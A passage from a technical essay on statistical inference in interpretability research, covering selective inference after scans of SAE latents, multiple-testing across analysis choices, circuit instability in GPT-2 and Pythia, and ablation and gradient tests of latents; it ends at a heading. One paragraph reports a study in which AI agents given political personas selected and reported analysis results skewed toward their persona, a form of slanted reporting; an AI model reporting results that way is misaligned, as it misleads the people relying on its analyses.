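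Splitting also discards information, because the prompts used to select the feature still contain some evidence about the size of its effect. Data carving recovers part of this information by testing on both sets of prompts while conditioning on the selection made with the first. *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014) reports that carving can improve dramatically on splitting, and *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) gives an example in which carving rejects the null hypothesis strictly more often than splitting at the same selective error rate.

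Cross-fitting is a simpler way to use all the data. It selects a candidate on each half, estimates that candidate's effect on the other half, and averages the two estimates. In simulations by Berman and colleagues, it was the best method for reducing bias when the candidates had similar true values. In a latent scan, however, the two halves may well select different latents, and the average then doesn't estimate the effect of either one.

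### Conditioning on the selection

Conditional selective inference uses the same prompts to select a latent and to estimate its effect. It compares the selected latent's score only with scores that would also have led to its selection.

The effect is easiest to estimate when a researcher reports every latent with a z score above 4.80 or below −4.80. Before selection, a latent's z score is roughly normal around its true value, with a standard deviation of 1. A selected latent's score cannot lie between −4.80 and 4.80, so its distribution is a normal curve with the middle removed, called a truncated normal. The 95% interval contains every true value for which the observed score falls outside the top and bottom 2.5% of this truncated distribution.

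If the researcher reports only the top-ranked latent, the cutoff is the runner-up's score instead. The table shows the resulting intervals for latent A's correlation, which she measured as 0.098. The last two rows assume that latent A's score is independent of the runner-up's.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, ignoring the search | 0.068 to 0.129 |
| Bonferroni over 32,768 latents | 0.023 to 0.173 |
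| Conditional on passing 4.80 | 0.054 to 0.129 |
| Conditional on ranking first, runner-up at 4.5 | 0.059 to 0.129 |
| Conditional on ranking first, runner-up at 5.9 | −0.001 to 0.126 |

Conditioning changes the interval very little when the runner-up is distant, but when the runner-up is close, the interval includes zero, even though latent A's corrected P-value is about 0.000009. This is because latent A could only have come first with a score beyond 5.9, and 6.3 is not unusual among such scores.

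Near-ties like this are common in a large SAE with many similar latents. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) found that conditional intervals for a winner varied a lot and became wide as the candidates' true values got closer together, and Berman and colleagues note that these intervals can even be infinitely long. A researcher who plans to condition should therefore select by a fixed threshold rather than by rank, so that latent A's interval doesn't depend on the other latents.

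The effect is still hard to estimate when a latent only just passes the threshold. With a z of 4.85, the conditional P-value is 0.78. This doesn't overturn the corrected test, which rejected the null hypothesis because z exceeded 4.80. The conditional test starts from the fact that z exceeded 4.80 and uses only the distance beyond it, which here is 0.05. The scan is evidence that the association exists but gives little idea of how strong it is.

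### Tree-Values

In a decision tree, the set of results that would have led to the same selection is harder to work out. *Tree-Values* (Neufeld, Gao and Witten, 2022) works it out for CART. The null hypothesis is that the true average responses of two groups, A and B, are equal. An ordinary test would reject this hypothesis far too often when it is true, because CART chose A and B by searching for the best split.

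They separate the data into the difference between the two averages, φ, and everything else. Holding everything else fixed, they ask what CART would have done for other values of φ. Increasing φ in size pushes the groups further apart, and reducing it draws them together. The selection event S is the set of all values of φ for which the tree would still contain A and B as the two sides of one split. The P-value is

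P = Pr(|φ| ≥ |φ observed|, given that φ is in S)

where φ has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²(1/n_A + 1/n_B), truncated to S. Here n_A and n_B are the group sizes and σ² is the variance of the noise.

In one example with 100 observations, the observed difference was −14.9, and S consisted of two intervals, from −19.8 to −1.8 and from 0.9 to 34.9. With a difference of 0 or 40, CART would have built a tree without this split. Each comparison between the chosen split and an alternative reduces to a quadratic inequality in φ. Solving these inequalities gives S exactly, without rerunning CART at every possible value of φ. Pruning adds a few more inequalities of the same kind.

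If the true averages of A and B are equal, then among datasets in which CART produces this pair of groups, P falls at or below α with probability exactly α. This guarantee requires independent, normally distributed responses with a known variance. In practice, the variance must be estimated from the data. Using the overall variance of the responses is cautious but loses a lot of power when the signal is strong. Using the variance left over after fitting the tree gave 94% to 95% coverage in simulations, though there is no proof for it.

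The main simulations used 200 observations, ten variables and a true tree with three levels of splits. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true difference between the two sides of a split.

| Level of split | Ordinary | Sample splitting | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 92% | 95% |
| 2 | 41% | 92% | 95% |
| 3 | 55% | 92% | 95% |

Sample splitting falls short here because it estimates the average true response over the test half, whereas Neufeld and colleagues define the target as the average over all 200 observations. More seriously, it grows the tree from half the data and so finds fewer of the true splits.

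CTree doesn't produce intervals for these differences, so they compared how well the methods found splits. When the true difference at the second level was small, CTree often stopped after one split and missed the larger difference below it. CART kept splitting, and the selective test confirmed more of the lower splits. But the selective intervals could be extremely wide when the signal was weak, because a small change in the data would then have produced a different tree.

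### The choice of a variable and the claim about it

The two kinds of test can give very different P-values on real data. The Box Lunch Study was a clinical trial of how portion sizes affect calorie intake. Earlier researchers had grown both a CART tree and a CTree on its baseline data, and both trees split first at a hunger score of 1.8. CTree gave this split a P-value below 0.001, while the selective test gave it 0.44.

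The P-values come from tests of different hypotheses. CTree tests whether hunger has a linear association with calorie intake, and corrects for the number of variables it could have chosen. The selective test compares the average intake of people below 1.8 with that of people above it, and accounts for CART having used the data to choose both hunger and 1.8. Selective inference is used for statements about what was chosen, such as the difference between two groups or the size of an effect, which CTree's correction does not cover.

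Neufeld and colleagues prefer the selective P-value here because the earlier researchers wanted to identify subgroups. That is reasonable, but a P-value of 0.44 is weak evidence that the subgroups are alike. If intake rises steadily with hunger, people on either side of any cut must differ on average. The test may have failed to detect the difference because conditioning on the split left little information.

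Similarly, a corrected scan supports the claim that latent A is associated with sentiment, but not the claim that 65% of the prompts that activate it are favourable, because that figure comes from the scan that selected the latent. If the researcher finds that activations above 0.8 best separate the two kinds of review, the corrected scan doesn't establish how well that cutoff separates them. She needs new prompts or a conditional test for that.

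### Binary outcomes and automatic selection events

Tree-Values assumes normally distributed responses, and a favourable-or-unfavourable label doesn't meet that assumption. *Selective Inference for CART with Binary Outcomes* (Nakamura, 2026) gives an exact test for two-valued labels, which works like a permutation test that allows only some shuffles. Starting from the real labels, it repeatedly swaps one positive label with one negative label, keeping the swap only if CART would still choose the same split and the same splits above it. It then compares the real difference between the groups with the differences in 199 relabelled versions.

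In simulations with no signal, a test that ignored the search found a false effect 35% to 99% of the time, compared with 4% to 6% for Nakamura's test with random tie-breaking. Nakamura's test had modest power. With 400 observations and true risks of 10% and 50% in two groups at the third level of the tree, the tree reached the right place in only 29% of datasets. The test detected the difference in 71% of those, or 21% of all datasets. With risks of 20% and 40%, it detected the difference in only 10% of the datasets where the tree reached the right place. These figures are for independent variables, and the results were worse for correlated ones.

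The researcher could run such a test on an SAE, since swapping two labels changes each latent's counts by at most one, but it would not answer their question. Its null hypothesis is that every observation in the group has the same probability of a positive label. At the top of the tree, the group is the whole set of prompts, so the null is false if any latent tracks sentiment. Rejecting it gives no further information about the latent that ranked first. The test also gives no interval for the effect size.

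Katsuoka and colleagues instead widen the range of algorithms. Their software, AutoSI, works out the selection event from the selection procedure's code. It moves the data along a line, much as Tree-Values varies φ, and records at each comparison in the code how far the data could move before the outcome changed. This works for any deterministic procedure that uses only arithmetic and comparisons. They demonstrated it on three variable-selection methods, including a lasso (a regression that drops weak variables) tuned by cross-validation, which no earlier exact method could handle.

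The simulations had only 20 variables, and AutoSI beat a weak competitor, a Bonferroni correction for all of the more than one million possible subsets of those variables. Still, AutoSI can be applied to several interpretability searches. Ranking latents by correlation is the simplest case it covers. Fitting a least-squares probe at each of 26 layers and keeping the best by cross-validated R² should also qualify. A logistic-regression probe would not, because it uses exponentials. AutoSI also requires normal responses with a known covariance, so it suits a response such as the log-probability of an answer better than a two-valued label.

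Neither method extends to a circuit search. Datasets differ in their prompts, which are strings of discrete tokens, so there is no response to move along a line. The exponentials in the network's calculations are a second obstacle. A researcher can avoid both problems by scoring the finished circuit on prompts that the search didn't use.

For scans of latents, the most promising idea may be to add some randomness to the choice. Bakshi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference with Randomized Regression Trees*, added noise to CART's comparison of splits and got much shorter intervals than Tree-Values, with similar predictive accuracy. The 2026 paper by Bakshi, Gao and colleagues does this for winners. Instead of always taking the highest score, it chooses each candidate with a probability proportional to

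exp(score / τ)

where a small τ makes the top candidate very likely to win. Because the researcher knows these probabilities, she can correct for the selection without working out its boundaries, and a near-tie no longer ruins the interval. In their first example, the standard conditional intervals were about six times as long. Choosing one latent from 32,768 requires only 32,768 such probabilities. She does have to make the random choice once and keep it, since drawing again until a favourite latent wins would be another search.

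### When labelled examples are scarce

If a template or program can produce labelled prompts, estimating the effect on fresh data is better than any of these methods, because it requires no assumption about the distribution of the scores and works for latents, probes and circuits.

Conditioning might be worth using when labels are expensive. Suppose a researcher has 300 hospital records, each labelled by a doctor. If she splits them in half, she searches 150 records, where the best of 32,768 unrelated latents would reach a correlation of about 0.35 by chance. She then estimates the effect on the other 150, with a margin of error of about ±0.16. Conditioning lets her use all 300 for both steps, but it relies on a normal approximation in the far tail, which is poor with 300 records and worse for latents that rarely fire.

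Shrinkage is a rougher alternative that uses the other latents to judge how much of a high score is noise. Berman and colleagues describe a version that pulls each estimate towards the overall average, keeping a share of its distance from that average equal to

variance of the true effects / (variance of the true effects + variance of the noise)

With 4,096 prompts, the noise in a correlation has a standard deviation of 0.016. If the true correlations average zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, latent A's estimated correlation shrinks to 62% of the measured value, from 0.098 to 0.061. This method works better with thousands of candidates. But if a few latents track sentiment strongly and the rest not at all, it shrinks the strong correlations too much.

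Labeling more records after the search may also take less work than expected. A latent with a true correlation of 0.3 needs about 256 records for an even chance of passing a scan of 32,768 latents. Once the researcher has chosen that latent, a single test needs only about 90 new records for an 80% chance of confirming it, and the correlation estimated from those records is free of the winner's curse.

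## Analysis choices that are not counted as tests

A multiple-testing correction requires either the number of candidates or a rerun of the whole search. For a conditional inference tree, the number is always available because the user supplies a fixed list of variables. A researcher who scans a language model may not know the number, because she may have tried several layers, prompt sets, ablation methods, metrics and SAEs before choosing the analysis in her paper. She may then correct only for the latents in the final scan.

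Twelve layers, three metrics and four prompt sets make 144 analyses. If the model doesn't represent the concept, each analysis has a 5% chance of a false positive and the analyses are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴ ≈ 0.9994

and about seven are likely. The 5% may already include a correction for 32,768 latents, since that correction limits the errors within one scan and takes no account of a choice among 144 scans. If she also corrects for the 12 layers but forgets the metrics and prompt sets, the probability is still 45%.

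Analyses of the same model overlap, so the real figure is lower. If the 144 analyses were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the figure would be 40%.

With 4,096 prompts per scan, correcting for all 144 scans would have raised the correlation she required of a latent only slightly, from 0.075 to 0.089. But she can make that correction only if she knows how many scans there were. Christensen, Haugegaard and Jakobsen (2026), in *Why reporting requires more than findings*, point out that Bonferroni's method presupposes a defined family of tests and a full report of them. They argue that the risk of a false positive is "unquantifiable rather than merely inflated" if some analyses go unreported.

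Correcting for every analysis a researcher ran may still not be enough. Gelman and Loken used the term "garden of forking paths" for cases where she runs only one analysis but would have run a different one if the data had been different. For example, she might drop very short prompts because the top latent behaves oddly on them. She runs one test, but the labels influenced her choice of test, so its P-value is too low.

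### How far the choices can move a result

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated a study of whether language models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number sway an estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of model family, system prompt, question and other settings, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present them as a robustness check.

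Readers can't see this kind of selection in a final report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents study whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 models to the same survey data and reported one. The effects reported by agents with a pro-immigration persona were on average 0.020 more positive than those reported by agents with an anti-immigration persona. After the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real effect, a gap of 0.008 remained. Across this question and three others, an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of 160 reports. Each analysis took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

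Analysis choices sometimes hardly affect the result. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave agents one human team's written specification from a soccer study and let them depart from it where they saw fit. Their estimates clustered around the team's original estimate. Researchers therefore have to measure how much the choices matter for each kind of claim.

### One task, 15,840 specifications

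In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) made that measurement for circuits in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task. Mahale built specifications, each a complete set of analysis choices, by combining options for seven kinds of choice. Every option came from published code.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to score edges | 7, of which 6 ran |
| Ablation method | 7 |
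| Type of corrupted prompt | 4, for the 5 ablation methods that use one |
| Evaluation metric | 4 |
| Size threshold | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

One objective crashed in the library's own code, which left 15,840 specifications. Only 7,561 of them produced a circuit, because in the others no circuit met the threshold rule. Almost all the specifications that used the comprehensiveness metric produced a circuit, so their share rose from 25% of the 15,840 to 52% of the 7,561.

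The study defined a claim as the sort of statement a company might file under the EU AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominate it (early, middle or late) and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed. The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different statements:

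F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here n_c is the number of specifications that give statement c, and N is the total. Before the main run, Mahale registered a threshold of 20% and required the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above it.

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement was "early layers, distributed", from 41% of the specifications, followed by "late layers, sparse", from 28%. The choice of metric had the most influence, but standardising it would lower the flip rate only to 59.4%.

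Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges, and circuits that differ so much in size will naturally get different descriptions. Those with 10,000 edges make up about two-thirds of the "early layers, distributed" group. Mahale therefore removed size from the statement, leaving only the layer band, and compared only circuits with the same number of edges. The flip rate fell to 27.1% (interval 25.5% to 28.6%), which is still above the registered threshold.

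That 27% averages very different cases. The table gives the flip rate at each size for the original statements. Their average with size held fixed is almost the same, at 27.5%. The last column is for random sets of edges.

| Edges | Specifications | Discovered circuits | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
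| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

Circuits of 5,000 edges or more always led to the same statement, presumably because they touch nearly every component. Without them, two analysts who each reported a small circuit of the same size would contradict each other about 45% of the time on average.

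A random baseline can mislead when results are pooled across sizes. With size held fixed, the flip rate was 27.5% for discovered circuits and 42.3% for random sets. Pooling all sizes reversed the order, with 73.2% for discovered circuits and 67.7% for random sets. A random set of 1,000 or more edges touches all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, so it can produce only one statement. These large sets therefore always agree with one another, which lowers the pooled rate. Even with size held fixed, the comparison is informative only up to about 200 edges, where the discovered circuits are more stable at every size.

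A flip rate doesn't identify which statement is wrong, so it is not an error rate. The smallest circuits answered only about half of the examples correctly, and a researcher who required faithful circuits would have rejected many of these circuits. The study covers one model and one task, and a registered replication on Pythia-160M had not yet been run.

### Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

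Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied the same instability on three models and three tasks. They bootstrapped each dataset 100 times, sampling its prompts with replacement, and searched for a circuit each time. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 for bootstrap samples, 0.79 for new datasets from the same source and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The bootstrap figure may overstate the problem, because new prompts should change the circuit at least as much as resampled ones do.

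Changing the method had a larger effect. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two methods that differed in how they averaged scores and in the ablation they used gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges, with three in common. Each circuit's output differed from the model's on about 20% of prompts, so there was no reason to prefer either on accuracy. Another pair, on the indirect object task, shared one edge. That pair is weaker evidence because circuits on that task gave outputs that differed from the model's on about 70% of prompts or more, and neither explains much of the model's behavior.

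Méloux and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of the instability. The estimates may be noisy because data is limited, or several circuits may fit equally well, as in the XOR networks. More prompts would help only in the first case. Measuring the instability is not enough to tell the two causes apart.

Bayat Makou and colleagues searched repeatedly for circuits on a copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were, and found different circuits that did the same job. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three searches on the same kind of prompt. Yet across the five models, circuits were as accurate on another search's test prompts as on their own, to within 2%. Edges found for only one word frequency also improved accuracy on the other frequencies, by 81% to 97% as much as on the frequency they were found for.

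To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and recite a memorised answer after another. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. So different circuits do not necessarily mean different mechanisms, at least for this copying task.

Mahale considers this explanation and rejects it for the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity*. Pairs of those circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, which is hardly more than their accuracies would produce by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.015. This evidence is inconclusive because kappa depends on a handful of errors when circuits have 95% accuracy, and circuits that fail on half the examples may not contain the full mechanism.

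Simple agreement between circuits is no better as evidence for the other side. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% even if their errors were unrelated. Their transfer tests are stronger evidence. The two studies also varied different things, and Mahale's changes to the ablation and the metric change what a circuit has to reproduce.

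Interchangeable circuits would support a claim that the model copies an earlier sequence, but not that particular edges or late layers are responsible, because researchers could have found different ones with another defensible search.

### Fixing, logging and reporting the analyses

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analyses before collecting data. Interpretability researchers can often generate their data in seconds, so the record needs to predate the run. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules survive a model's training, committed every metric, threshold and prediction to version control before reading the relevant data, then listed each prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable.

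Guo and colleagues separated their planned analyses from later ones and reported a prediction that failed. They had expected interactions to account for more than half of a certain error term in at least three of four models, but this held in only one. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) enforces advance planning by dividing the work among AI agents. Agents that rebuild a paper's data are not allowed to test the effect of interest, and another agent fixes the list of alternative analyses before any agent runs one.

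A researcher could still explore widely and then register only the analysis that worked. Vaccaro's template includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried beforehand, but the researcher could lie. Even with a registered plan, a researcher who runs 144 analyses and reports the best one still has to correct for 144.

**A log of every run** supplies that number. A script should automatically record the layer, metric, prompt set, SAE, seed and result of each run. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) points out that work done by prompting an AI assistant leaves no auditable record by default. A log still misses the analyses she would have run if the data had looked different. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public platform for the negative results, partial results and replications that papers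 leave out.

Reporting every variant, known as multiverse analysis, lets readers see whether a finding holds in 140 of the 144 analyses or in only seven, which is about what chance would give. Intermediate counts are hard to interpret because the analyses are correlated, so 30 of them could all show the finding by chance.

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis would produce a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having AI agents run many analyses. Human teams had analysed the immigration data in an earlier study, and 13.5% of the reported results fell in the most extreme 5%. A low m-value suggests that an analyst selected an unusual result. A result with a high m-value can still be false, because every reasonable analysis might share the same confound.

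### Putting the choices inside the permutation loop

If a program makes the choices, a permutation test can include them. The researcher shuffles the labels, giving each prompt the same new label in every prompt set that contains it. She runs all 144 analyses on the shuffled labels, puts their results on a common scale and records the largest. This is the maxT method extended to search across whole analyses, and it uses the same formula for the P-value. With 999 shuffles plus the original labels, she runs 144,000 analyses, which is manageable for correlations. She doesn't need to retrain the SAEs for each shuffle, because their training uses no labels, but she does need to retrain the probes.

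A loop that reruns the analysis on shuffled data can follow a rule such as "use the layer with the best validation score" or "if no latent passes, try the next prompt set". It can't reproduce a decision a researcher made by reading examples and forming an impression. An AI agent's decisions are easier to repeat. At the prices Miao and colleagues report, rerunning an agent's entire analysis on 19 shuffled datasets would cost about $32. Each rerun would have to start with no memory of the real results.

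Vesely and Andreella (2026), in *Post-Selection Inference for Multiverse Analysis in Mixed-Effects Models (PIMAX)*, offer a related method for regression models. It randomly reverses the signs of the observations' contributions to each test statistic instead of shuffling labels, and it uses the same reversals in every specification. For clustered data, such as prompts from shared templates, it first reduces each cluster to one number. The output includes a P-value for the whole set of specifications, a lower limit on how many have a real effect and an adjusted P-value for each. The researcher can choose her preferred specification after seeing all the results. The guarantee holds for large samples and covers only the specifications on her list.

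Another option is the e-value, a measure of evidence that remains valid when averaged over dependent tests. *The role of e-values in multiverse analysis* (Rognon-Vael and Rossell, 2026) found that e-values had moderate power, slightly below that of the Benjamini-Yekutieli correction unless there were many specifications.

### Whether exploratory work needs a correction

Some researchers object that none of this should apply to exploratory work. Corrections make real effects harder to find, and at an early stage a false lead may result only in an extra follow-up experiment. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman took the strongest position, that "No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons" (quoted in *Frequentist versus Bayesian approaches to multiple testing*).

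Statisticians disagree about when multiple tests need correction, and *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues, 2026) lists their positions. Bender and Lange call for correction in confirmatory studies, while Rutherford thinks unplanned experiments are the ones that need it. Goeman and Solari see no reason to skip it when testing large numbers of molecular markers, which is the closest case to a scan of latents.

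Hoffmann and colleagues propose that researchers should correct for multiple testing if and only if they emphasise some results because of their small P-values, whether or not they call the study exploratory. Suppose a company tests three doses of a drug, finds a significant effect only for the third and recommends selling that dose. Even if the company says it tested three separate hypotheses, under this rule it has to correct for three tests because it singled out one dose for its P-value.

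Under this rule, a researcher who names the top latent must correct for every latent and scan she chose it from. She could avoid the correction by reporting all the results with equal emphasis, but then she couldn't single out any of them as a finding.

Researchers can leave exploration uncorrected if they report it as exploration and then test the result on new data. Richter and colleagues objected in 2026 that prespecified plans do not suit exploratory physiology. Christensen and colleagues answered that researchers may explore freely if they disclose what they tried and don't present the outcome as confirmation. A guide to interpretability research, *my research process key mindsets truth seeking*, similarly accepts case studies during exploration but asks for quantitative tests and randomly chosen examples afterwards.

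*HiPACE* (2026) studied how SAEs represent families of related concepts. Its registered measure gave a correlation of +0.41 where the prediction was a negative correlation, and the study traced this result to differences in family size. It reported the failure, developed a new measure on one set of families, and froze the procedure before scoring any family in a second set.

The researcher with 144 analyses can do the same by picking one latent and fixing the layer, metric, SAE and prompt filter before she generates new prompts. A single test at 0.05 on those prompts is then valid, however many analyses she ran earlier.

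## From a significant association to a claim about mechanism

A latent that passes a corrected scan, and then a single test on new prompts, very probably has a real association with sentiment. Researchers usually want to go further and claim that the model represents sentiment with this latent, or uses it to judge a review, but an association may not support either claim.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an interpretability finding can fail. Multiple-testing correction addresses part of one of them.

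| Failure | Example | Does multiple-testing correction help? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The best of 32,768 unrelated latents looks like a sentiment latent | Yes, with errors that come from the search |
| Poor fit | The best circuit of the permitted kind still disagrees with the model on most prompts | No |
| Several explanations fit equally well | Two different circuits both reproduce the behaviour | No |
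| The measurement doesn't match the claim | A probe can read a concept, and the researcher reports that the network computes it | No |

Even within estimation error, correction leaves out the winner's curse and the variation between random seeds, which need fresh data and repeated runs.

A latent can have a tiny P-value and still predict the labels poorly. Latent A had a corrected P-value of about 0.000009, but its correlation with sentiment was 0.098, so it accounts for only about 1% of the variation in the labels. If no single latent does much better, calling one of them "the sentiment latent" is a poor description of how the model represents sentiment.

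A measurement can seem to support a claim that it doesn't test at all. Linear CKA, a popular score for how similar two networks' activations are, can look like support for a particular mapping from one network to the other. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) fitted such mappings between pairs of Pythia models and then rotated them at random. The rotation ruined the mappings, lowering the median R² from 0.82 to −0.96, but CKA stayed at 0.61. The mapping doesn't appear in CKA's formula, so more data would not have exposed the problem.

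Circuit studies have subtler versions of this problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits built from whole components consist largely of the same MLP blocks whatever the task. Ablating these blocks lowers accuracy more than ablating random components does, but because the blocks are largely shared across tasks, they reveal little about how the model performs any one task. Circuits built from single neurons differ between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. The scoring method can also inflate a circuit's accuracy. Some studies keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, not just the edges that the search selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so a high score obtained this way is weak evidence about the selected edges.

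### Ablating latents that pass a test of association

*Null Controls* also measured how often a strong association in an SAE comes with a matching effect on the model. It trained SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using Wikipedia text. It split the text by article, with 60% used to train the SAEs, 20% to work out what each latent responds to, and 20% to test the effect of ablation.

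In this experiment, a concept is a next token. A token's enrichment for a latent is its frequency right after the latent fires divided by its overall frequency. For each latent, the study found the token with the highest enrichment, and the latent passed if that enrichment was above 4.

To check the threshold, the study scored four null latents for each SAE: a random direction, a real latent's direction with its coordinates scrambled, a noisy copy of the same direction, and a latent that almost never fired. All 16 failed, but they were easy to reject. None scored above 1.2, while the real latents behind the scrambled and noisy versions scored between 137 and 187. A threshold of 2 or 100 would also have rejected all 16, so the check gives little evidence about latents that only just pass.

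The study then took the 150 most enriched latents from each SAE and subtracted each one's contribution from the model's activations. If a latent helps the model predict its token, removing it should do more damage to predictions of that token than to other predictions. The test statistic was

S = (increase in loss on the token − increase in loss elsewhere) / standard error

A latent passed if S was above 1.96 and the loss on its token had risen. The study ran the same test on the same token with control latents that fired about as often and as strongly but had a different top token.

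Of the 600 latents, 191 could not be tested because their tokens were too rare in the last part of the text, and four had no suitable control. Of the 191, 118 shared one token, the "send" in "Townsend", which occurred 140 times in a single article and never in the test articles. Among the other 405, 45% of the enriched latents passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The 95% interval for the difference was 29 to 58 percentage points.

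The comparison with controls slightly favors the enriched latents, because each had one chance to pass while the controls were judged by a majority of three. With one control per latent, the control pass rate is 2%, close to the 2.5% expected by chance. Enrichment is informative either way, since 183 of the 405 enriched latents passed and chance alone would let through about ten. But more than half of these very strongly enriched latents failed.

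Some of the enriched latents may have failed the ablation test because it missed a real effect. To measure the test's sensitivity, the study ablated the directions along which the token's logit rises fastest, which should have an effect. In Pythia-160M the test detected 90% of these directions, while only 40% of the enriched latents passed, so misses at this rate would explain few of the failures. But the directions were chosen for their strong effect, and the test would presumably miss latents with weaker effects more often.

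The check failed in Pythia-410M. At layer 8, the test detected only 7% of the directions, and in 93% of cases removing the direction hurt predictions of the token less than it hurt other predictions. A failed ablation test in that model is therefore hard to interpret.

The result also depends on the intervention. When the study switched latents on where they were normally silent, 65% of the 405 made their token easier to predict, including 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test. Another 30% passed neither test. The activation test had no matched controls, so its 65% is less reliable than the 45% that passed the ablation test.

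The study fixed its main comparison in advance but changed the data split, the definition of a concept, the ablation and the controls after a first run. That run gave 46% against 7% for the controls, so the changes mostly affected the control result. The experiment covers a simple kind of concept in small models, so 45% is not a general rate for SAE latents.

### Why observations don't determine an intervention's effect

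Guo and colleagues give a mathematical reason why association and effect can come apart. Suppose two latents have the same activation, x, on every prompt, and the model's output is also x. The model could be computing

output = a × (first latent) + (1 − a) × (second latent)

for any number a, since every choice of a gives x. If a researcher raises only the first latent by 1, the output changes by a, which might be 1, 0 or −5. Every prompt she could collect is consistent with all of these values. A permutation test would correctly find that both latents are associated with the output, and no correction would bring her closer to knowing a.

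Real latents are rarely exact copies, but the same difficulty arises whenever an intervention moves the activations in a direction that natural prompts don't. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. Each group in their evaluation data had at most eleven prompts, so the differences between activations within a group covered at most ten directions, out of hundreds or thousands. A typical steering edit adds a multiple of a latent's direction to the activations, and nearly all of that edit lay outside those ten directions.

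The proof concerns what observations alone can establish. A researcher who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient of the output, which in the example above gives a directly. For an edit Δ to the activations, the predicted effect is

α = average of Δ · ∇F

where F is the log-probability of the correct answer. This takes one backward pass per prompt.

They tested the prediction on four models, each with an SAE at one layer. They ablated latents one at a time and compared the actual change in F with the changes predicted by the gradient and by a linear probe, which regressed F on the latent's activation at the last token. Errors are in standard deviations of F within a task.

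| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probes scored worse than chance because a prediction of zero counted as a miss, and a probe on the last token predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there. In a separate comparison, the probe's slope and the gradient's prediction for steering were both clearly nonzero for 141 pairs of a latent and a task. They had the same sign in 114 of these pairs (81%).

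The probes do worse at estimating the size of the effect. The gradient's prediction was typically only 3% to 5% of the probe's slope. Noise in the slopes can explain only part of this gap, because simulations with noise alone gave typical ratios of 7% to 23%. Two other causes contribute about equally. On natural prompts, a latent rises and falls with many others, so its slope also includes their effects. The output is also a nonlinear function of the activations, so a straight line fitted across prompts can have a very different slope from the curve at any one prompt.

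Gradients describe the effects of small changes, so they can mispredict the effects of large ones. When Guo and colleagues steered by five times a latent's maximum activation, the effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for about two-thirds to three-quarters of the latents they had selected observationally. To learn the effect of steering at that scale, a researcher has to run the intervention.

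An observational scan can still produce a good shortlist of latents to intervene on, even if its scores are bad predictions of what each latent does. Sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient had larger effects on held-out prompts than sets chosen by correlation or by rank tests, in all 28 combinations of model and task. But the gradient-chosen sets had no statistically clear advantage over those chosen by the feature-importance method behind the Turkish example, which is observational and uses the Benjamini-Hochberg rule.

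An intervention can also fail to test the claim being made. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model that was choosing between two possible capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also carried over to new questions. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the answer, because their activations were nearly the same on every question. The model needs these neurons to stay near their usual values, and the experiment gives no sign that they encode the identity of a city. Comparing them with random neurons was a suitable way to test whether they matter to the output, but testing what they encode required the swap.

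### Two pathways that each suffice

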